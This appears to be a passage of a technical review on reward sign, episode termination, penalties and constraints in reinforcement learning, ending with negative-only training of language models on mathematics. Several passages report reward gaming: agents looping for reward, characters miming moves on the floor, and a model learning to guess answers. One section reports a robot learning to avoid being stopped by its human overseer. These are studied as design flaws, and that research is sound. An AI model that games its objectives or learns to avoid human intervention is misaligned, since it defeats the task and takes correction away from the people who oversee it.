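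The failure of the positive reward is too large and consistent to be chance. The third reward's advantage over the negative one is much less certain, since it rests on three training runs and is as small as 97% against 93% in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues also tested the third reward only in tasks where the agent should finish. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this reward can bias the agent towards termination in tasks where it should survive. An untrained agent is easy to tell apart from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative at first. The agent may then learn to end episodes quickly before it has learned anything from the expert.

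### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent learn a reward for the ending. They add an artificial state that follows every real ending and that the agent never leaves. They add it to the expert's recordings too, and the discriminator judges it like any other state. If the reward there is r, ending the episode is worth an additional

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ)

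With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.2, this comes to 19.8. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent loops, the artificial state is more common in the expert's recordings than in the agent's, so D is high there and the agent gains by finishing. If the agent falls over and the expert doesn't, D is low there, and under the third formula falling brings a lasting penalty. The method can therefore favour either long or short episodes, depending on what the expert did.

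The first tests, on the one-legged Hopper, showed how misleading the sign of the reward could be. An untrained discriminator that always output 0.5 gave the robot a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up. With this reward and no recordings of the expert, the robot scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also beat an agent that had learned to copy the expert's actions directly. A researcher who tested only on Hopper could therefore mistake the effect of a constant positive reward for successful imitation.

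A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. With the same positive formula, it learned neither task, even with 600 recordings of people doing them in virtual reality. With a learned reward for the end of the episode, it quickly learned both.

The method works less well when there are several ways to end an episode. In Jena and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in only 26% of episodes in GoToDoor. Every door leads to the same artificial state, so the agent gets the same large reward after a wrong door as after the right one. Only the rewards for the earlier steps differ. Some of the shortfall may come from Jena and colleagues' use of their own version of the method, which learned only from the agent's latest experience, whereas the original also reused older experience.

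*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that can be used to check an imitation program for either bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can. The imitation programs receive only demonstrations from an expert that makes the best choice, not the rewards.

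Freire and colleagues ran three public versions of GAIL 15 times on each task. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random choice on EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite results. A published comparison between GAIL and another method could therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

A program that learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short recordings had a different fault. It compared recordings of equal length and ignored endings, and in these tasks any two such recordings have the same total reward. It therefore learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random initial rewards. Whether it stayed or left depended on chance, so its results on both tasks ranged from random to perfect.

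The problem also arises with much larger models. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used recordings to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots. Their learned reward is positive for the expert's actions in familiar states, negative for other actions there and zero in unfamiliar states. An agent could collect the positive rewards indefinitely by never completing its task. The simple solution they describe is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward so that none is positive. This suits tasks that end when the robot succeeds. But if the robot could also end an episode by failing, the same shift could give it a reason to fail.

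### Time limits and real endings

A program can create a similar error by treating a time limit as a real ending. Suppose a walking robot receives +1 per step and never falls. With γ = 0.99, its state is worth 100. Its training episodes stop after 100 steps, and the program records each stop as a termination. If the robot can't tell one step from another, one update in every 100 sets the value of the next state to zero, and the other 99 use the current estimate V. The estimate settles where

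V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives about 50, half the true value. The error also grows as the robot improves, because a robot that falls early never reaches the limit. In some of the tasks in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a standard agent kept up at first with one that knew how much time was left, but levelled off once it often reached the limit.

The right correction depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0, or jump, which gives +1 but lands it in a trap with a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, so that the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward. An agent that doesn't know how much time remains can't learn this policy.

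If the time limit is only a convenience for training, the program should treat it as truncation. With this correction, a Hopper agent trained in 200-step episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. An agent that received the remaining time in 300-step episodes learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained it some distance because the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. An agent with neither correction and no discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

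The correction also helped agents that learn repeatedly from stored experience. How often an agent runs out of time depends on its policy, so old records of time-outs become misleading as the policy changes. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, a standard agent did much worse when it stored more experience. Once the program stopped treating time-outs as endings, the agent learned faster and the amount of stored experience hardly mattered.

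Current software makes this correction easier. Gymnasium, which Towers and colleagues describe, reports termination and truncation as separate signals, and its standard time limit triggers only truncation. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, uses the same two signals. Its environments restart automatically when an episode ends, so the next observation comes from a new episode. The library therefore keeps the old episode's final observation, which the agent needs to estimate the value after a truncation. Gymnax, a similar library, has separated the two signals since version 1.0.

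The designer still has to decide which interruptions count as terminations. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a robot learns to adjust a trained policy while a human expert can stop it when it is about to make a mistake. When the program treated each stop as a termination, the robot learned to avoid being stopped, even though the added reward was zero throughout, because a stop removed all the reward it could have received afterwards. It also abandoned much of its original policy, and its success rate fell sharply. The paper's solution is to treat a stop as truncation, so that the value of the next state still counts.

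The opposite mistake is to ignore the effect of a real ending. Some agents learn to reach goals by estimating which states tend to follow each action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found that such an agent overrates risky actions if failures end its episodes. A failure cuts off all the states that would have followed, but the method compares only the relative frequencies of the states that did occur. The paper corrects the estimates for the missing states, using only a signal for whether the agent failed. In navigation and walking tasks, the corrected agents survived more often and reached more goals. The method still counts running out of time as survival, even though the agent might have failed soon afterwards.

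### When −1 per step works well

Termination bias can be useful when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated two-jointed arm −1 per step until its tip reached a target and almost stopped moving. They compared this with two schemes in which every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Both gave the arm +1 for each step on the target. For all other steps, one gave a penalty based on the arm's distance from the target, and the other gave 0.

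When the arm ran out of time, it moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed the same and the episode continued, so the penalties kept accumulating. The designers could also add a penalty for each reset. In one of their examples, an arm runs out of time three times, each after 100 steps, receives a penalty of 20 for each reset and then reaches the target in 25 steps. Its return is −3 × (100 + 20) − 25 = −385.

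The arm learned fastest with the distance penalty, but a reward of −1 per step produced the best final behaviour. The table gives averages over 30 training runs for each scheme, with test episodes of 5,000 steps.

| Scheme | Steps to reach a large target | Steps to reach a small target | Steps spent on the large target | Steps spent on the small target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 until the target | 18.5 | 43.0 | 4,492 | 4,289 |
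| Distance penalty, +1 on target | 56.9 | 70.2 | 4,174 | 4,007 |
| 0, then +1 on target | 49.6 | 72.4 | 4,033 | 3,825 |

The schemes differed in more than the sign of their rewards. Only the first ended an episode at the target, and only the first required the arm to slow down there, which probably helped it stay. The experiment therefore supports the design as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the penalties.

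An agent that receives −1 at every step also has to find the goal by chance before it can learn which actions lead there. Vasan and colleagues found that learning went well if an untrained agent reached the goal often enough, and their rule of thumb was ten times in 20,000 steps. This number depended heavily on the time limit. When the task was to swing a ball into a cup, an untrained agent succeeded about 47 times with a limit of 10 steps and less than once with a limit of 5,000. With long limits, the agent could spend most of its time stuck in unhelpful positions. In this design, running out of time doesn't end the episode, so changing the limit doesn't change the task.

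They then trained two real robot arms and two wheeled robots to approach objects using camera images. Each robot received only −1 per step and had no prior training. All four learned within 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, −1 per step was only slightly faster than a reward for moving the camera closer to the target.

On harder tasks, a reward of −1 per step can give an agent too little guidance. Scherer and colleagues compared it with their learned reward in simulated tasks such as making coffee and putting away a hammer. Both agents had the same recordings and initial training, but the one with the learned reward also had a term that kept it close to the expert's behaviour. Each agent's score measured how often it failed over the whole of training, from 0 if it always succeeded to 5 if it never did. The agent with −1 per step scored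 3.12 for coffee and 3.54 for the hammer, while the one with the learned reward scored 0.24 and 0.03. After the shift described above, the learned reward is never positive either, but it varies from one action to the next, so the agent can learn which actions are better before it has completed the task.

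## Do penalties and early termination teach caution?

A penalty for accidents makes an agent careful only if it is large compared with the reward the agent can earn by taking risks. If the penalty is too large, an agent that still has many accidents does best by doing nothing, and it may never learn the task. Ending the episode at an accident avoids some of this difficulty, because the agent's loss then depends on how much reward it would otherwise have earned.

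### How large should a penalty be?

Suppose a car earns +1 for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and 0 if it stays parked. On a fraction q of its trips it crashes halfway, which ends the trip and brings a penalty of P. Without discounting, a successful trip returns 10 and a crash returns 5 − P, so setting off has an expected return of 10 − q(5 + P). If the car crashes on one trip in 100, this is

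10 − 0.01 × (5 + 3) = 9.92 with a penalty of 3

10 − 0.01 × (5 + 2,000) = −10.05 with a penalty of 2,000

With the smaller penalty, the car drives and accepts the crashes. With the larger one, it stays parked.

Setting off and staying parked are equally good when P = 10/q − 5. If the designer wants the car to stay parked whenever it would crash more than once in 100,000 trips, the penalty must be about a million. But a car that is still learning might crash on half its trips. Its expected return from setting off would then be about −500,000, so it would learn to stay parked before it had learned to drive.

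*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but in seven of the nine papers the crash had the higher return. The same happens in the example above whenever the penalty is below 5, because the car keeps its reward for the first half of the trip.

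They then calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. With a penalty of 15 in the example, a success returns 10 and a crash returns −10, so the car breaks even at one crash per successful trip, or one every 15 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine papers' rewards, driving was better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap of that size.

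The way researchers choose rewards may help explain why some penalties in driving research are too small for real roads. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen the rewards for eight papers, and in every case they had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. A penalty strict enough for real roads could have kept their early agents from driving at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the agent improves. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead keeps updating an estimate of the penalty it needs and receives that penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state, such as lava in a grid world.

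Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit instead of a price. The agent maximises its return, but only among policies that satisfy

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ε

Here cₜ is a cost at step t, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, E is the average over many episodes, and ε is the limit. The designer can say how many crashes are acceptable without deciding how many kilometres a crash is worth. Many algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, which they raise while the agent exceeds the limit and lower while it stays below. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) point out in *CaT* that such methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings. A limit doesn't rule out inaction either, because a parked car satisfies any limit on crashes. Until the agent can drive within the limit, parking may be the only policy that satisfies it.

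### Ending the episode at a fall

Designers of walking robots often give no penalty for a fall and just end the episode. The robot then loses the reward it would have received by staying up. Suppose it gets +1 per step and γ = 0.99. If it would otherwise have walked forever, it loses 0.99 × 100 = 99 by falling. If it would have fallen three steps later anyway, it loses only 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 2.94. The lost reward therefore grows with the robot's skill, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for penalties, and the designer doesn't have to adjust anything.

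This works only if the future rewards lost by ending early have a positive total. With a reward of −1 per step, termination bias would favour falling. Termination alone also can't teach an agent to turn down a dangerous task. In the car example, a crash with no penalty still returns 5, which is more than the parked car's 0, so the car will set off however badly it drives.

Ending the episode also keeps useless experience out of training. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy recordings of human movement, such as walks and backflips. The reward at each step was positive and grew as the character's pose and speed came closer to the recording. An episode ended after 20 seconds or as soon as the torso or head touched the ground. A character that falls mid-backflip can rarely get back into it. Without early termination, most of the data from early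 training would show characters struggling on the floor, and the neural network would use much of its capacity to learn about that.

The table compares characters trained with and without early termination. A score of 1 is the highest possible return. All the characters began their training episodes at random points in the recording, and no episodes ended early during the tests.

| Movement | With early termination | Without |
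|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Some characters trained without early termination lay on the ground and mimed the movement, which still earned part of the reward. Early termination greatly improved the acrobatic movements but hardly helped walking. Most of the results come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues observed consistent behaviour across runs. The comparison can't separate the effect of the lost reward from that of the better data, because early termination changed both.

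### Terminating in proportion to the violation

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints, such as not applying more than 3 newton-metres of torque at any joint, hitting the ground too hard or knocking its knees. They first tried ending the agent's rewards whenever it broke any constraint. The robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking at least one. Every step then looks like the end of an episode, so the agent can't tell better actions from worse ones.

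Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), makes the loss depend on the size of the violation. For each constraint i, the program calculates

δᵢ = pᵢ × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation)

with the fraction capped at 1. The number pᵢ sets the highest possible probability of termination for that constraint. The largest δᵢ becomes δ, the probability of termination at that step. The program doesn't actually toss a coin or restart the robot. It multiplies the current reward and the value of everything that follows by 1 − δ, which gives the same result on average.

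For example, suppose a joint's limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent excess was 2, and pᵢ is 0.25. If the joint applies 4 newton-metres, δ is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of its present and future reward. If it applies 3.5 newton-metres, the robot loses a sixteenth. The robot therefore learns from reducing a violation, even before it can avoid violations altogether. As with ordinary termination, the rewards must be positive.

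Collisions of the body or knees and hard impacts of the feet had a pᵢ of 1 throughout training. For most other constraints, pᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.25, so the robot could explore at first and had to be more careful later. The table shows the results for walking on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs. N-P3O is a constrained reinforcement-learning method that Chane-Sane and colleagues reproduced.

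| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all reward | 0 | No walking learned |
| CaT with every pᵢ set to 1 | 0 | No walking learned |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a real Solo-12 robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles: stairs climbed forwards, stairs climbed sideways, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. On the sideways stairs, it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts and often did not try to cross them. Another version treated following the speed command as a constraint, so failing to move when commanded also counted as a violation. It succeeded in 85% of attempts on the sideways stairs and 91% overall, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.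 They suggest that this version was more likely to try unsafe movements to follow the command.

Badly chosen constraints can also prevent useful behaviour. Some of the constraints were meant only to make the robot move naturally, for instance by keeping its body level. These normally applied only on flat ground. When they applied everywhere, the robot's success rate fell to 34%, because it has to tilt its body to climb.

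### Learning from a person who may stop the agent

A passenger who is uncomfortable with a self-driving car's behaviour may take over without being able to say exactly what was wrong. As the previous section described, a robot can lose much of its original skill when a program treats such interventions as terminations. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) keep the termination but also use it to work out what the person objects to.

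In their model, each action has a hidden cost c, and the costs add up over the episode. The probability that the person stops the agent at step h is

ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ − b)

where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and b sets how tolerant the person is at the start. With b = 5, the probability is 0.7% when the costs add up to 0, 50% when they add up to 5 and 95% when they add up to 8. A cost can also be negative, in which case good behaviour makes up for earlier mistakes.

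The agent never sees the costs, so it estimates them by finding the values that best explain when the person stopped it and when they didn't. Every step without a stop is therefore informative. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. Learning is slower when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more bad action then hardly changes the probability of a stop.

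An action that is safe early in an episode can be risky later, after the person has lost patience, so the agent treats the total cost so far as part of its current state. Tennenholtz and colleagues developed two algorithms that use this idea. TermCRL, for small tasks, keeps a table of estimates and underestimates the costs of rarely tried actions so that the agent doesn't rule them out too soon. TermPG, for larger tasks, trains several neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate. It also discounts future rewards more heavily when termination is likely.

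"Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator" tests TermPG on simplified Atari games and on a driving game, including one test that used data on real people's decisions to stop the car. It reports that TermPG learned quickly and did much better than alternatives such as a direct penalty for being stopped. With a direct penalty, the agent still has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the stop.

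### Agents that forget disasters

An agent that has learned to avoid accidents may later start having them again. This can happen to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by Q-learning from a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids accidents, new experience gradually replaces the records of them. The network then trains only on safe situations, and its value estimates for dangerous ones can drift upward until the agent enters them again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the records of the penalty are replaced too.

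Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a DQN on a simple game. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off and dies if it goes too far. The DQN soon learned to stop near the top. With more training, it went back to always walking right and kept dying periodically.

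Their solution is to train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability F that a disaster will happen within the next few steps. It works as follows:

1. When a disaster happens, the program saves the last k states before it in a permanent store of dangerous states.
2. It saves earlier states, and those from uneventful episodes, in a store of safe states.
3. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores, so it keeps seeing disasters however rare they become.
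4. In each update of the DQN, the program subtracts λF from the value of the action that led to the new state, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If λ is 40 and the fear model gives a 25% chance of disaster, the agent gets a penalty of 10 before anything has gone wrong. The program raises λ gradually from 0, so an unskilled agent can still explore.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 episodes. The model also worked well for balancing a pole on a cart, but only when it gave enough warning. With k = 5, some agents still failed often, because five steps before a fall was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used k = 20. They also tried training the DQN more often on its records of disasters, but this didn't help.

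The results in three Atari games were mixed. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the standard DQN never scored, while the agent with the fear model learned to cross. In Asteroids, the fear model led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same, so the higher score didn't come from greater caution.

The fear model could make an agent avoid places that it ought to visit. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the fear model is accurate, every reward is between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the agent loses at most λε in average reward per step. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 for λ = 0.5, which is negligible, but 0.4 for λ = 40, which could be a large part of the average reward.

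### Separate values for reward and punishment

MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in 2017, keeps two sets of value estimates, one for positive rewards and one for penalties. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, describe it and develop it further. For positive rewards, MaxPain uses the ordinary Q-learning update. For penalties, it assumes that the agent will take the worst action at the next step instead of the best:

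Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α [r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]

Here r⁻ is the reward if it is negative and 0 otherwise, and min Q⁻(s′, a′) is the lowest estimate among the next actions.

Suppose stepping into a pit gives a reward of −10, γ is 0.9 and there are no other rewards. For an ordinary agent, moving to the edge is worth 0, because it can always step back. If the update instead uses the minimum value among the next actions, moving to the edge is worth −9, and moving to the square before it is worth −8.1. The negative values spread outwards from the pit and shrink with distance. The agent chooses actions by combining the two sets of values, so it tends to keep away from the pit unless the route past it offers enough reward to outweigh the risk.

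Such a design draws on evidence that brains process reward and punishment in partly separate systems. Wang and Uchibe add a link between the two halves of the agent. Each half has its own policy and loses value when that policy departs from the other's, so the goal-seeking half takes more account of danger and the danger-avoiding half takes more account of the goal. They also store each half's experience separately. In a three-room grid world, when the link was strong, agents with a single shared store often went back to risky shortcuts, while those with separate stores kept their penalty estimates and avoided more collisions. The return to shortcuts resembles the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues found, and has a similar remedy.

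Wang and Uchibe then tested the methods on a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and laser scanner in three mazes. The robot received +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. Each method had five training runs. A standard DQN took the longest routes and collided most often. Wang and Uchibe report that their method learned more stably and safely than the alternatives, and that its routes were competitive in length.

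The separation probably accounts for only part of the difference. Soft Q-learning, which uses a single reward and averages over actions instead of assuming the best one, also had far fewer collisions than the DQN. Wang and Uchibe tuned two settings of their own method in these experiments but took the settings of the other methods from an earlier study.

Constrained reinforcement learning also keeps danger separate from reward, but its aim is to hold violations below a stated limit. MaxPain learns from collisions without such a limit and has to balance avoiding them against reaching the goal, so the designer still has to choose how much weight each gets.

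### When people give the rewards

People who train agents by hand tend to use penalties sparingly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, by Knox and Stone, collects evidence from several experiments. In one by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave positive rewards more often than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. In Knox and Stone's earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose agents played Tetris very badly gave more positive reward than negative.

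As the first section explained, this habit can create a loop that yields more reward than finishing the task, unless the agent discounts later rewards heavily. Knox and Stone tested this in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They took the feedback of 19 people who had trained agents on the task, built a model of each person's rewards, and used each model to train new agents with different discount factors. With γ = 1, none of the 19 models produced agents that reached the top within the 400-step limit, and with γ = 0.99 only one did. Agents with these two discount factors collected more reward per episode than agents with γ = 0, but did far worse at the task. However, the trainers had taught agents that looked only at the next reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead.

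A second experiment therefore set the discount factor, γ, before training began. Forty-two people trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robots again did worse as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be.

Two-thirds of the trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and 35 of the 42 created at least one loop with a positive total reward. Even among the trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half created such a loop. The seven who created no such loop each gave at least about 1.6 times as much negative reward as positive. Some trainers seem to have adapted to the robot. One, whose robot had γ = 0.9, reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

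## Can a language model learn from its wrong answers alone?

A language model can get better at mathematics through training that only makes its wrong answers less likely. Zhu and colleagues showed this for two models in the study introduced in the first section. Later experiments suggest that this method works mainly when a model can already solve the problems some of the time. With other models, or after long training, it has made performance worse.

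### Training on half of the reward

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program samples several answers to a problem and checks each one automatically, for instance by comparing its final number with the known solution. Every token then gets the whole answer's reward of +1 or −1. The expected reward on a problem is therefore

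(probability of a right answer) − (probability of a wrong answer)

Positive-only training, which uses only the right answers, raises the first term. Negative-only training lowers the second.

Zhu and colleagues trained two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers to each problem. For comparison, they also used PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from both right and wrong answers.

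They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. To reduce noise, they sampled a larger number n of answers, counted the c right ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of them would include a right one:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is right, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Pass@1 measures how often a single answer is right, and Pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve in 256 attempts.

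The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages. AIME 2025 is a set of problems from a difficult competition for American school students.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
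| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, negative-only training came within a point of the standard algorithms at Pass@1 and outscored them at Pass@256. Positive-only training also improved Pass@1, but with four or more attempts per problem the model did worse than before training. On AIME 2025, positive-only training gave the best Pass@1.

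The AIME differences at Pass@256 are less impressive than they look. The competition has 30 problems, so 46.7% is 14 problems and 53.3% is 16. Because the model answered each problem exactly 256 times, one lucky answer could add 3.3 points.

The weighted method in the last row uses both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. It matched or beat every other method on MATH for up to 64 attempts. On AIME 2025, it was best or tied for best at every number of attempts except one.

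Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over its options, helps explain these patterns. It fell quickly during positive-only training. The model settled on a few ways of answering, so further attempts at a problem were often nearly the same as earlier ones. Negative-only training left entropy close to its original level.

### What a penalty does to the other tokens

A model gives every possible next token a score. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Zhu and colleagues worked out how training changes these scores. If the model has produced token y in a wrong answer, and πᵧ is the probability it gave that token, the changes are proportional to

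−πᵧ(1 − πᵧ) for the token y

+πᵧπᵥ for every other token v

After a right answer, the signs are reversed.

Suppose the model is about to write the result of a sum. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a wrong number, 0.3 to the right number and 0.1 to some other token. It writes the wrong number and gets a penalty, so the scores change by

−0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 for the wrong number

+0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 for the right number

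+0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 for the other token

With a step of size 1, the new probabilities are 0.504, 0.383 and 0.113. The right number gained most of the probability that the wrong number lost, although nothing in the update identified it as right. It gained more than the other token only because the model already assigned it three times the probability.

The factor 1 − πᵧ preserves much of what the model has learned. A wrong answer also contains ordinary words and grammar, and the model assigns a probability near 1 to many of those tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the change is only −0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0099. Negative-only training also stops changing the model on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong.

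An entropy bonus can also keep a model's answers varied. But it makes likely tokens less likely and unlikely ones more likely, whether or not they are right, so it can promote tokens that make no sense. Penalising a wrong answer instead favours plausible tokens.

Training only on correct answers can make other correct methods less likely. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the first word of one correct method, 0.08 to the first word of another correct method and 0.02 to a mistake. If it uses the first method and gets a reward, the same step changes these to 0.913, 0.069 and 0.018. The second method loses about a seventh of its probability even though it is also correct.

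### Why the two halves give different results

Positive-only and negative-only training have the same objective. Every answer is either right or wrong, so if the probability of a right answer is p, positive-only training raises p and negative-only training lowers 1 − p, which is equivalent. These results therefore do not show that penalties contain a kind of information that rewards lack.

The token example shows this if the third token is also wrong. Penalising that token changes the scores by +0.06 for the first wrong number, +0.03 for the right number and −0.09 for the third token. Adding the changes from penalising the first wrong number gives totals of −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03. Rewarding only the right number gives the same changes, in the same order, of −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18, 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21 and −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03. With unlimited samples, penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones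 would therefore make identical updates, apart from technical details such as limits on the size of each step. Multiplying the positive rewards by 0.1 would change only the size of the updates.

Real training uses a handful of samples, so it matters which of them contribute to the update. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using each of two correct methods half the time. Negative-only training doesn't change the model, because there are no wrong answers to penalize. Positive-only training rewards whichever method the model happens to use, and one step of size 1 raises that method's probability from 0.5 to 0.622. Rewarding the other method would have the opposite effect, so the average change is zero. But the method that becomes less likely is sampled less often and has fewer chances to recover, so over many updates the model can end up using only one.

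On a very hard problem, all eight answers may be wrong. The model then learns nothing from them under positive-only training, while negative-only training makes eight corrections. But as with the 100 buttons in the second section, each wrong answer may give little information about the right one.

### Why the model must already half know the answer

Negative-only training moves probability mostly to the other answers the model was already likely to give. If the right number in the token example had a probability of 0.1% instead of 30%, and a second wrong number had 39.9%, penalising the first wrong number would raise the right one to only 0.102% and the second wrong one to 51.7%. Training would have to suppress that mistake next, then any others more likely than the right answer. Rewarding the right number would raise its probability directly, but the model would produce it only about once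 in 1,000 attempts.

The MATH results fit this explanation. Negative-only training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers correct more often, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts was 96.9% both before and after.

Qwen3-4B is an even clearer case. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and an ordinary mode. In thinking mode, it scored 94.5% on MATH at Pass@1 before this training. Zhu and colleagues trained it in ordinary mode, where negative-only training brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%. The model already had the ability and learned to use it in ordinary mode. Positive-only training didn't bring out that ability, and it made Pass@k on MATH clearly worse.

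### Tests on other models

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They concentrated on Qwen models, which are unusually good at reasoning, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. The weighted method did not show this decline, so they suggest that a model may need some reinforcement of right answers, or that negative-only training could come before ordinary training.

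Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three models and a different set of mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B again; Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further training; and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. The researchers trained each model for 300 steps. When training on both right and wrong answers, they used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

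| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess answers without working them out | No steady progress, then garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

Negative-only training therefore helped only the model on which Zhu and colleagues had already shown that it works, and even there it merely matched DAPO at Pass@32. In Qwen3-8B-Base, it kept moving probability away from the model's most likely tokens until irrelevant ones started to appear in the answers. The penalties suppressed the usual mistakes but did not keep the model close to a right answer.

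The effects on diversity were more consistent. Positive-only training lowered entropy and shortened the answers, while negative-only training kept entropy up and lengthened them. Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences in the answers and found that negative-only training produced the most new ones, while positive-only training produced the most that had appeared in earlier right answers. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, negative-only training did worse than positive-only training on the practice problems but better on new ones.

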